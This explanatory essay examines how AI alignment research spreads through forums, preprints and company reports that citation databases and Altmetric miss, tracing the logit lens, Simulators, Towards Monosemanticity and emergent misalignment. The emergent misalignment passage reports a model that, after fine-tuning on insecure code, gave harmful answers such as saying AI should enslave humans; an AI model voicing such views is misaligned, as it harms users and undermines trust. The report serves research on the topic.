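# How alignment research influence spreads outside citation databases

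## Where does alignment research appear, and what do citation databases record?

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them without doing harm. It includes mathematical theory about rational agents, experiments on language models, and proposals for government policy. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used a clustering algorithm to sort the field's texts into five groups, which they labelled agent alignment (systems that act in an environment); tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models); value alignment (working out what people want); alignment foundations (the basic concepts); and AI governance. The related term "AI safety" is broader and vaguer, and most published counts use it instead.

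In most sciences, universities and funders estimate a researcher's influence partly from citations, the references that one scholarly work makes to another. Citation databases such as Scopus and OpenAlex index these works and count the references between them. Alignment researchers publish much of their work on forums, blogs and company websites, which these databases cover poorly. A low citation count may therefore mean that few people used a work, or only that the database did not index it.

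The word "impact" also covers attention, uptake, quality and influence. Suppose a researcher posts a new test for deception in language models. If four hundred people vote for the post or share it, it has received attention. If a student at another institute runs the test on a different model and writes up the result, that documented use is uptake. Quality concerns whether the test detects deception, which neither the votes nor the write-up can establish. Influence is a change in what other people think, write, build or decide that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the post. The student's uptake involved almost no influence if the student was a week away from writing the same test. Influence can also go unrecorded, as when an engineer reads the post and drops a flawed test of her own without ever mentioning why.

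Votes and citations are indicators, meaning countable traces that someone takes as a sign of influence or quality. A citation does not always amount to uptake. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how the free database Semantic Scholar uses software to sort citations into background information, use of methods and comparison of results. A background citation shows that the citing author knew the work existed, but little more.

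### The outlets

LessWrong is a discussion forum of the rationalist community that covers alignment among many other subjects. The Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot. According to Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, would-be members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, typically by posting good alignment work on LessWrong, and a job in the field is not enough. Readers on both sites vote on posts and discuss them in public comments.

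Alignment papers mostly appear on arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports and research posts on their own websites. Individuals and small institutes keep blogs, and code repositories such as GitHub hold the software and data behind experiments. Peer review in machine learning happens mainly at conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the largest, but alignment papers there compete with papers from the rest of the field. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) could take AI ethics papers from the proceedings of two dedicated conferences, but they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone.

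Kirchner and colleagues inventoried these outlets in 2022, and their inventory remains useful as history. They collected 707 arXiv papers, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites. They also collected 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 manuscripts from outside arXiv and 23 books. The arXiv papers make up about 12 per cent of the total. Posts are generally shorter than papers, so the forum's share of the items overstates its share of the research.

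Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the figure of 707 was also too low. They had extended an older list by hand, and the number of arXiv papers on it dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. So they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and added the 4,621 papers that scored above their threshold. With those included, arXiv papers outnumber Alignment Forum posts by more than two to one. The classifier's performance was middling, at 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and many of the added papers are probably borderline. How much alignment research is outside the scholarly record therefore depends a lot on what one counts as alignment research.

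There is firmer evidence that applied work, on agents and tools, tended to appear on arXiv, while work on foundations, values and governance tended to appear on the Alignment Forum. A database that covers arXiv but not forums will therefore record the field's applied work much better than its theory.

### Why researchers publish informally

Speed is the reason researchers give most readily. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described how someone who expects human-level AI within two years feels there is no time to stand around writing. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, said that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter.

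David Krueger, a machine learning professor, reported three other reasons in a LessWrong post, *Publish or perish* (2023). When he urged safety researchers outside universities to write up their work for machine learning venues, they answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger calls this a stylised account of a few conversations, so it is evidence that some researchers give these reasons, but not of how common each one is.

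They did not persuade him. He argued that researchers who talk only to people they know lose the strangers who might have contributed, and he suggested that funders make money conditional on legible output. He added, in what he called a cynical point, that unpublished research works as a moat that makes newcomers come and talk to the insiders and keeps more skilled competitors away.

Some commenters on the post made a decent case for the other side. One had worked on alignment full time for two years without a peer-reviewed paper, and believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same effort on journals. He thought that for some projects, getting results into a conference would cut the amount of research done by half or more. Another replied that this calculation was wrong because the author does the work of producing a paper while most of the benefit goes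 to other people. A third had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who had never heard of the authors and could not tell what the articles meant. These are anecdotes from people with a stake in the answer. But the disagreement is partly about which readers matter, and a researcher who wants to reach two hundred specialists may be right to skip the conference.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read papers and blog posts before release, and that this influenced which projects people took on. Research that stays inside a company leaves no public record, even in informal outlets.

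### How a citation database works

OpenAlex, a free index of more than 320 million works, is a good example because it publicly documents its procedure, which begins with collecting records. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists the main sources: Crossref and DataCite, the agencies that register digital object identifiers (DOIs, permanent codes for scholarly documents), PubMed, arXiv, thousands of university repositories, publishers' feeds, and the text of open-access PDFs.

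OpenAlex often receives several versions of the same paper, such as a preprint, a journal article and a copy in a university archive. According to its *Works Overview*, the software merges copies that share a DOI, a PubMed number or an arXiv number into one work. Otherwise, it looks for a likely match by comparing titles and author names. A copy that matches nothing becomes a new work, unless it lacks both an identifier and a usable title.

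According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, the system takes each work's reference list from the source record, or from the PDF if the work is open access, and tries to match every entry to a work it already holds. It tries the DOI first, which is highly reliable. If there is no DOI, it uses other details, which are less reliable. Each match adds one to the cited work's count. The system drops references to works it does not hold.

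When a paper cites a journal article, an arXiv preprint and an Alignment Forum post, the database's software finds the article by its DOI and may find the preprint by its title and authors. It searches for the post, finds no record and discards the reference. Without a record, the post has no citation count at all, rather than a count of zero.

OpenAlex gets its records from registration agencies, repositories and publishers, and an ordinary web page goes through none of them. Registering a DOI is the usual way to get a document into these sources. Documents without a DOI therefore often have no record, even though OpenAlex can create one from a title.

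Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's subscription database, is much stricter. It covers publications selected by an advisory board. Elsevier's *What are preprints?* (2024) explains that a preprint appears only on the profile of an author who already has peer-reviewed work in Scopus, so a researcher with only preprints does not appear at all, however widely used the preprints are. Scopus does not record citations to or from preprints, and it excludes preprints from all metrics.

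Semantic Scholar draws on a wider range of sources. Kinney and colleagues describe more than 50, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers and the project's own web crawler. Software extracts the bibliography from each PDF and links its entries to works by approximate matching of titles and authors, so a cited work doesn't need a DOI. Because the process depends on PDFs, a company report in that format has a fair chance of being included, probably better than that of a report that exists only as a web page.

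Google Scholar has the loosest entry rules of the four. Its crawlers search the open web, and its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* do not ask for a DOI. They do ask that a site consist primarily of scholarly articles and that each article have a machine-readable title, author and date. An individual can upload a PDF with a headed bibliography, link to it from a publications page and expect it to be indexed within several weeks. Read literally, these rules would exclude LessWrong, which mixes essays, fiction and research. Google Scholar also groups the versions of a work and pools their citations, so a paper keeps the citations to its preprint, which it loses in Scopus.

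### How the choice of corpus decides who looks influential

AI safety research can look very different depending on the corpus, the set of texts a study counts. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two subscription indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, in November 2023. They also followed references from 11 well-known papers, which brought in some arXiv work, and ended with 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that fail on mislabelled or unusual data. In the inventory by Kirchner and colleagues, the largest cluster was alignment foundations, whose most prolific writers were Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, with 154, 95 and 94 texts.

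Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for parts of the community. But they chose their examples of "influential" contributions by citation count from the 383 papers they reviewed, so a forum post could not make that list however many people had built on it. For their 2026 study, they added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, on the grounds that recent safety work often comes out as preprints and blog posts. Their safety corpus grew to 1,780 papers, partly because of the wider search and partly because another 20 months had passed.

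Researchers can have good reasons to leave preprints out. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, took their papers from twelve conferences, mostly through DBLP, a computer science bibliography. They argued that unreviewed papers may not represent a research community well, that many preprints would be counted again as conference papers, and that searching all of arXiv for relevant work would distort the sample. Excluding preprints does limited harm to their study of who writes papers with whom, but it would do far more harm to a study of whose ideas spread.

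Companies that publish on their own websites lose counted citations too. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using OpenAlex as their main source. They found that OpenAlex omitted papers on company websites and listed none from Anthropic. It did hold most arXiv papers, and Anthropic's researchers post some of their work there, so it may have included some Anthropic papers without linking them to the company. Either way, a search by institution would have returned no papers or citations for Anthropic. After scraping the company's site and filling in citation numbers from other sources, Strauss and colleagues counted 8,127 citations for Anthropic's research on generative AI, or 131 per paper, compared with an average of 22 for the universities.

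Strauss and colleagues mention in a footnote that even the repaired data seem to be missing an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, on training language models to follow instructions. Their dataset held only an earlier version, with no citations attached. OpenAI's total in the study is 17,709, below Stanford's 19,701, the highest of any university. The missing paper would raise OpenAI's total to roughly 30,000, so this one failed match placed OpenAI below Stanford instead of above it.

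In the newest count, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. This is strong evidence of growth in mainstream venues, but it doesn't measure activity on the forums.

| Study | Where the texts came from | Period | Safety or alignment texts |
|---|---|---|---|
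| Kirchner and colleagues | arXiv, Alignment Forum, blogs, wikis, talks, books | to 2022 | 6,062, before the classifier's additions |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) | Scopus, Web of Science, followed references | to November 2023 | 383 |
| Strauss and colleagues | OpenAlex and company websites, eleven institutions | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 |
| Roytburg and Miller | twelve conferences | 2020 to 2025, last year incomplete | 2,874, plus 609 shared with ethics |
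| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) | the 2025 collection plus preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers | to July 2025 | 1,780 |
| Silva and Oduro | ten conferences | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 |

Roytburg and Miller counted more safety papers than Silva and Oduro, although the two studies covered nine of the same conferences and Roytburg and Miller lacked the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML. Their extra venues explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from what each pair counted as safety research, which Silva and Oduro describe as their main design decision.

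### Comparing two indicators

If citations miss so much, another indicator, such as forum votes or downloads, might stand in for them. The usual check is a rank correlation, Spearman's coefficient, which measures how far two indicators put the same items in the same order. It runs from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (exactly reversed). Where no items tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

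where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Say five papers rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by votes and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 by citations. The differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The coefficient uses only the order of the items, so one very popular paper cannot dominate it as it can an average. A high coefficient shows only that two indicators rank items similarly, which may be because both depend on the author's fame. An item also needs a value on both measures to be included. A comparison of forum votes with Scopus citations can therefore use only posts that later became indexed papers, which are unlikely to be typical of the forum.

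## How does an idea travel from a forum post into papers and practice?

Showing how an idea got from one researcher to another requires following a single work through dated documents to see who used it and what they wrote down. A correlation between votes and citations cannot show this. Four works are documented well enough to trace this way: two LessWrong posts, a report on a company's website and an arXiv preprint. All four became famous, so they show which routes influence can take, but not how often ordinary posts influence others.

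### The logit lens

A language model such as GPT-2 turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and adjusts the list layer by layer. After the last layer, it multiplies the list by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. In *interpreting GPT*, posted at the end of August 2020, the pseudonymous LessWrong user nostalgebraist did this conversion early, on the lists from the middle of the model. The results mostly make sense. The very first layers sometimes give nonsense, but after that the lists convert to a rough guess at the next token, which later layers refine. nostalgebraist named this technique the logit lens and had not seen the observation made elsewhere.

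If h is the list of numbers after a given layer and W is the conversion matrix, then

model's output = LayerNorm[h + r] W

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] W

where r is everything the remaining layers add and LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step. The logit lens sets r to zero.

A citation database would not have recorded the post's notebooks, comments or revisions. The post came with a notebook of code that readers could run. Two commenters suggested comparing each layer with the model's input as well as its output, and nostalgebraist added a section crediting them. A second notebook, released in May 2021, applied the lens to other models.

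The first clear trace in the scholarly record that names the post as its starting point is from March 2023, when Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out to repair the method. The logit lens worked badly on several newer models. On two of them, its top guess was often just the input token, in more than half the layers. The likely reason was that different layers encode the same information differently, so Belrose and colleagues trained a small correction for each layer:

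TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The tuned lens uses a matrix A and a list b, chosen so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It predicted the final output much better than the logit lens. It could also help detect prompt injections, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions, with perfect or near-perfect accuracy on five of nine tasks.

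The tuned lens team worked at EleutherAI, FAR AI and three universities. They cite the post, thank nostalgebraist for "discussions leading to this paper", and name four other works that had used the logit lens. Uptake is rarely documented this well. Even so, a database such as OpenAlex would record the preprint and the citations it receives, but would normally drop the reference to nostalgebraist's post because it matches no record. Anyone who later cites only the tuned lens gives the post no credit.

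Other uses leave even less of a trace in citation databases. A chapter on the teaching site of the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, introduces the logit lens as the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model and attributes it to "an anonymous blog post". Forum posts were still linking to that post, by nostalgebraist, in July 2026.

### Simulators

On 2 September 2022, a pseudonymous author called Janus published "Simulators" on LessWrong. Janus argued that a model like GPT is something like a simulator rather than an agent with goals of its own, and that it can generate many different characters, which Janus called simulacra, without sharing their goals. Scott Alexander explained the idea to readers of his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, in *Janus' simulators* (January 2023).

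The idea reached the scholarly record that May in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, where Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a role, or more exactly as keeping many possible roles open at once. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions claims to be thinking of an object but has not picked one. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate the answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. The paper cites Janus for both the simulator and the set of roles held open, and its reference list gives the post's date and web address. *Nature* published the article in November 2023.

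Murray Shanahan writes in *Large Language Models*, an overview of his work on his own website, that the role-play angle "draws heavily" on Janus's post. It is hard to get better evidence of influence than a direct statement from the person influenced. The article also had other sources. Shanahan had already written about the temptation to treat chatbots as people, and his co-authors, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, brought the picture of a conversation as a tree of branching possible worlds from their 2021 paper.

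Other authors then began to cite the article for the post's idea. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) is about prompts that make a model converse in character. To explain why these prompts work, it uses the "simulacra and simulator framing" and cites Shanahan and colleagues for it. This is ordinary academic practice, since its authors may well have met the idea there. A database would count the citation toward Shanahan and colleagues' article, and the count would not lead back to Janus.

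### Towards Monosemanticity

Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity" on its own research site in October 2023. Neural networks have long been hard to interpret, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. To address this, Anthropic's researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity as a much larger set of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one recognisable thing.

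*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of research on the inner workings of language models, says these results "inspired a flurry of followup work" and lists eleven examples, all from 2024. They include another Anthropic web report, papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a tweet by Nora Belrose, first author of the tuned lens paper, announcing that EleutherAI was releasing sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B. A citation database would include the preprints but probably miss the web report and certainly miss the tweet, although the release it announced may have been among the most useful items on the list for other researchers. On LessWrong, a March 2024 post used the logit lens to understand autoencoder features.

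It is harder to say how much of the flurry Anthropic's report caused. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had posted a preprint that applied sparse autoencoders to language models in September 2023, a few weeks before the report. One of them, Lee Sharkey, and two other colleagues had described preliminary experiments on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe also list seven papers on sparse representations from language-processing research, the earliest from 2018.

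The uptake may also have had a common cause outside the research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside neural networks) "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. If he is right, funding and Anthropic's prestige drew some researchers to sparse autoencoders as much as the company's results did. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its work in the area, so even a widely adopted method can lose supporters.

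### Emergent misalignment

"Emergent misalignment", by contrast, started as a preprint, which Jan Betley and colleagues posted on arXiv in February 2025. They had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans.

Other groups published follow-up work within months, also mostly as preprints. By June 2025, OpenAI researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that control the effect, and Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had produced it in models with only half a billion parameters. In January 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the original work.

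A database that covers arXiv could track nearly all of this, but its citation count could still be wrong. The *Nature* article has a new title, "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment". Software that merges versions by comparing titles could treat it as a separate work and split the citations between two records. Scopus doesn't count citations to preprints, so its count would start only with the *Nature* article, almost a year after other researchers had begun to build on the result.

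### The channels

Citations are supposed to record influence through reading, but reading leads to a citation only if the reader later writes a paper. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability researchers shared their work on blogs and forums, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI.

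When researchers influence each other through conversation, the written record is at best an acknowledgement, like the one to nostalgebraist. Such conversations are common because the field is small and concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The publication Transformer describes researchers whose close friends and partners work in the same office or at one of the leading AI companies. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that when recruiting he finds it much easier to message someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Ideas presumably also spread faster among people who know each other than to anyone else.

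Mentoring introduces newcomers to ideas. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry to interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. The logit lens was part of these newcomers' reading. One candidate's MATS application, posted on LessWrong in May 2022, links to nostalgebraist's post. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, also linked to it in the annotated reading lists he published in 2022 and 2024.

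Staff take ideas with them when they change employers. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues published a series of web articles between March 2020 and April 2021. Several of them then moved to Anthropic and used the term heavily in their reports, and it became the name of a field. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives further examples. Jan Leike, who had proposed a method for supervising advanced AI while at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI in 2021. Around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote a long, unreleased document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that deep learning would scale up easily. The history is one participant's account, written to hold colleagues responsible, and outsiders cannot check what it reports about private documents.

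Code spreads with very little explanation of the ideas behind it. Belrose and colleagues released ready-made tuned lenses for the most commonly used models, so an engineer can apply the method without reading the paper, let alone the post behind it. Influence is even harder to trace inside companies. *What just happened?* gives its author's understanding that ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Some alignment researchers had joined that project because they expected a model that could look things up to be more honest.

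Newsletters and social media mainly bring a work to people who would not have found it otherwise. Alexander's essay probably did this for "Simulators", but there is no record of whether any of the role-play paper's three authors read the essay.

### Hidden citations

Authors sometimes use an idea without citing a source. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in 1968 that scientists stop citing a discovery once everybody knows it, which is why physicists who write about general relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) tried to count these "hidden citations", in which a text clearly refers to a discovery without citing the publication that introduced it.

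Their main source was the full text of about 708,000 physics papers posted on arXiv up to January 2019. They used a statistical model to group the phrases around each citation, along with the cited papers, into topics. They called a phrase a topic's catchphrase if it pointed to that topic more than 95 per cent of the time. "Quantum discord", for example, did so in 1,916 of 1,919 occurrences. They called a paper foundational if it accounted for more than 5 per cent of the topic's phrase occurrences. They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper used a catchphrase without citing any of the topic's foundational papers. When specialists chose the foundational papers for 20 topics by hand, the software had found nine in ten of them.

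Meng and colleagues found 343 physics topics with hidden citations. On average, a foundational paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. Some papers had more hidden citations than ordinary ones, such as the 1981 paper on cosmic inflation, which had 8.8 times as many. The researchers say in their abstract that hidden citations outnumber ordinary ones for influential discoveries, but they also report that a topic with 5,000 ordinary citations has only about 1,000 hidden ones on average. They call the figures for individual papers provisional, because their method finds hidden citations for a whole topic and then has to divide them among its papers.

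The more often authors mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source (a rank correlation of -0.61). The number of citations the topic already had made almost no difference. About 60 per cent of the hidden citations came from papers that cited an intermediary, often a review or a later application, which itself cited the foundational paper. Credit moved from Janus to Shanahan in much the same way.

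Shared data can also be mentioned without a citation, and it is closer to alignment's tools and code than a theory of the early universe is. *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* covers 500 biobanks, collections of biological samples and health data for research. On average, 41.2 per cent of the articles that mentioned a biobank cited none of its reference papers.

The mechanism very likely operates in alignment too, but the ratio cannot be applied there. The arXiv texts end in January 2019, before any of the four works traced here existed. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in computer science, but that field is much larger and older than alignment. Their method also needs a foundational paper that other papers cite in a form the database can match, and every foundational paper they found had a database record. A forum post would rarely meet these conditions, so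 there is no basis for doubling a post's citation count to allow for hidden citations.

Alignment posts also lose much of their credit because citation databases drop references that papers do include. Belrose and colleagues cited nostalgebraist, for example, but the database omits the reference. To separate this loss from papers' failure to cite the posts at all, someone could search the full text of recent papers for "logit lens" and count how many do not cite the post. This would work for a phrase as distinctive as "logit lens", but not for "simulator", which engineers have used for decades.

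### Source, independent discovery or shared cause?

When two texts contain the same idea, one author may have taken it from the other, each may have worked it out alone, or both may have got it from a third source. Dates can rule out borrowing in one direction, but an earlier date does not show that the later author read the earlier text. A peculiar name or unusual formula in both texts is better evidence, as is known contact between the authors. A statement by the borrower is the best evidence. The tuned lens has all these kinds of evidence. For the role-play article, the evidence is Shanahan's statement and the article's use of Janus's vocabulary.

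Knowing an idea's source still does not show how much difference the source made. In the tuned lens paper, Belrose and colleagues mention that Din and colleagues proposed a fairly similar method at the same time. Without the tuned lens paper, researchers would probably have had something like it within weeks, so its counterfactual impact may be small even if many people use it. If both groups started from nostalgebraist's logit lens post, the coincidence does not reduce that post's impact, because the post led to both methods. But in 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had already trained classifiers to read predictions from the intermediate layers of image models, so someone might have tried the same with GPT before long, even without the post.

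The sharpest dispute over missing credit concerns mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Language-processing researchers had been publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about language since at least 2016, and in 2018 they started BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the subject. When researchers from the alignment community began to publish similar work at conferences, some of the language-processing researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the workshop, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents. Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing uses a small classifier to test what information a model's layers contain.

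In activation patching, researchers replace part of a model's internal activity and watch how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from natural language processing, point out that Nanda's popular interpretability guide attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. They add that popular tutorials often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who follow them are unlikely to find the earlier work.

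The newcomers replied that their detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree. They accept that the discovery of induction heads, components that work together to continue a repeated pattern, went beyond earlier studies of single components, and they credit the newcomers with making the subject popular. Nanda conceded that his community had not engaged with the specialised language-processing venues. One obstacle was a preprint policy that the main language-processing association has since dropped.

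The critics seem to be right about credit in several cases, and the reply about depth does not address that complaint. But a missing citation does not prove copying. Many language-processing researchers did not know about the forums either, and two groups that study the same models but read different outlets will sometimes invent the same method independently. Both groups also drew on earlier research on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, so some of the overlap probably comes from that shared source.

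Some earlier work has begun to receive overdue credit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, includes work as old as a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton in the field's history. A database will record these citations like any others, although the complaint was that researchers had done much of the recent work without knowing about its predecessors.

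## What has altmetrics research found about online attention?

Altmetrics are indicators drawn from online traces of research, such as tweets, blog posts, news stories and saved references. In *altmetrics*, a manifesto first posted in October 2010, Priem, Taraborelli and colleagues (2011) argued that scholars could no longer rely on their usual ways of deciding what to read, because peer review was slow, a first citation could take years, and some influential work was never cited. Meanwhile, researchers were doing more of their everyday work on the web, where it left traces that a computer could count. They saved papers they once kept on a shelf in Mendeley, a program for storing and citing references, and held conversations on blogs and social networks that they once had in the hallway.

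Priem and colleagues counted blogs and other self-publishing, which would include alignment forum posts, among the new forms of scholarship. They expected altmetrics to be essential for sorting through this work because the older filters did not cover it. They suggested that peer review might one day run entirely on altmetrics. But they told researchers to find out whether the new indicators reflected impact "or just empty buzz", partly by comparing them with expert judgements.

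### How Altmetric collects mentions

The best-known provider is Altmetric, a company founded in 2011 that belongs to the Digital Science group. Many journals display its coloured ring, with a number in the middle, beside their articles. Altmetric tracks a piece of research only if the research's web page carries a persistent identifier, Altmetric follows the website that hosts the page, and someone mentions the research in a source that Altmetric tracks. Accepted identifiers include DOIs, arXiv and PubMed numbers, and book ISBNs.

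When a blogger links to an arXiv preprint, Altmetric's software finds the link, opens the preprint's page and reads its meta tags, which are labels in the page's code that readers do not normally see. According to Altmetric's instructions for publishers, the software needs at least two of these tags, including a unique identifier, although a DOI alone is enough for most journal articles. The software then adds the mention to the record for that identifier. For news stories and policy documents in English, it also searches the text for unlinked mentions of research.

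Altmetric only tracks blogs that someone has added to its list. According to its page *Suggesting a new source to be tracked*, Altmetric covers more than 16,000 blogs and 14,000 news sources, and asks that a blog have a feed and often discuss scholarly work. It does not track email, journal clubs or private forums, so it misses the Discord and Slack groups where many interpretability researchers used to share their results.

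### The Attention Score

Altmetric combines the mentions into one number, the Attention Score. Each type of source has a default weight, which the software adjusts for the particular mention:

score ≈ Σ (default weight × adjustment)

The score adds up the points for all the mentions that count, and it is always a whole number. An older list of weights in the University of Adelaide's *Attention Score* gives 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post, 3 for a Wikipedia page or policy document, 1 for a tweet and 0.25 for a Facebook post. Adjustments reward reach and discourage self-promotion, so a mention in a large newspaper adds more than one in a local paper, and a mention by a doctor whose followers are doctors adds more than one by a journal's automated account. The software also rounds up the points for some small mentions. In an example on an archived Altmetric help page, one Facebook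 post raises a paper's score by 1, and three more posts add nothing.

Outsiders cannot reproduce an article's Altmetric score. Davis (2021), in *Unpacking The Altmetric Black Box*, examined a medical article with one blog post and 25 tweets. Altmetric's published weights at the time, which gave a tweet 0.25 points, implied a score of about 11, and the older weights implied 30, but the actual score was 25. Altmetric had recently changed the published weight of a tweet without announcing it, and some readers thought the algorithm had changed. Christian, in *A ‘no update’ update*, replied for the company that only the documentation was new, and that a tweet had always counted for between 0.25 and just over 1, most often 0.25, depending partly on how often the account had already shared the paper or others from the same website.

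That reply accounts for the 25 points, an average of 0.8 per tweet, but it doesn't let anyone check them. Davis wanted Altmetric to publish the full method or drop the number. The company's chief operating officer answered in the comments that readers can inspect the mentions behind any score, and that the adjustments are meant to stop a journal from raising a score by repeatedly tweeting its own paper. That purpose is reasonable, since simple counts would be easier to inflate, but nobody outside the company can calculate the score.

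Mendeley readers do not count toward Altmetric's score because, according to Digital Science, Altmetric cannot show who saved a paper. Altmetric describes the score as a measure of attention, not quality, and advises comparing scores only within a discipline.

### What happens to a forum post

A LessWrong post usually has no persistent identifier. When someone tweets a link to one, Altmetric's software opens the page, finds no identifier and has no record to attach the tweet to. However many people tweet the link, the post gets no Attention Score, just as it has no citation count in OpenAlex. Altmetric would therefore count tweets linking to the tuned lens preprint but not tweets linking to nostalgebraist's logit lens post, which the preprint grew out of.

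If Altmetric tracks a forum as a blog, a forum post that links to an arXiv preprint adds about five points to the preprint's score. Altmetric counts only direct mentions, so a tweet that links to the forum post rather than the preprint adds nothing to the score of either. If an author uploads a version of the post to arXiv, later mentions of that version count, but earlier mentions of the post do not.

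Plum Analytics' *Identifiers for All Types of Research Output* lists web addresses among the identifiers used by PlumX, a rival to Altmetric. PlumX could therefore, in principle, follow a page that has no DOI. Altmetric's requirement keeps its records tidy, but it excludes much of the self-published work that Priem and colleagues hoped altmetrics would help people sort.

### Do altmetrics agree with experts?

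Priem and colleagues asked for altmetrics to be compared with expert judgement, but it took more than a decade for researchers to do this well. Every few years, the UK assesses its universities' research, and the universities submit their best work. In the 2021 round, two subject experts agreed a score for each article, from 1 (recognised nationally) to 4 (world-leading), for its originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) compared these scores with altmetrics in 34 fields in *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?*.

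The assessment's organisers gave the researchers provisional scores for 148,977 journal articles. The researchers removed duplicates, articles published after 2018, articles without a DOI or a Scopus record, and everything from their own university. They also removed the 23.6 per cent of the remainder that had no Altmetric record, which left 67,030 articles from 2014 to 2018. For Mendeley readers and Scopus citations, they used a second set of 67,736 articles from 2014 to 2017, whether or not they had an Altmetric record. They calculated a separate rank correlation for each field and year, so that older papers would not appear better just because they had had more time to collect mentions. They then reported each field's median across the years. The assessment's rules required everyone to delete the individual scores afterwards, so nobody can rerun the analysis.

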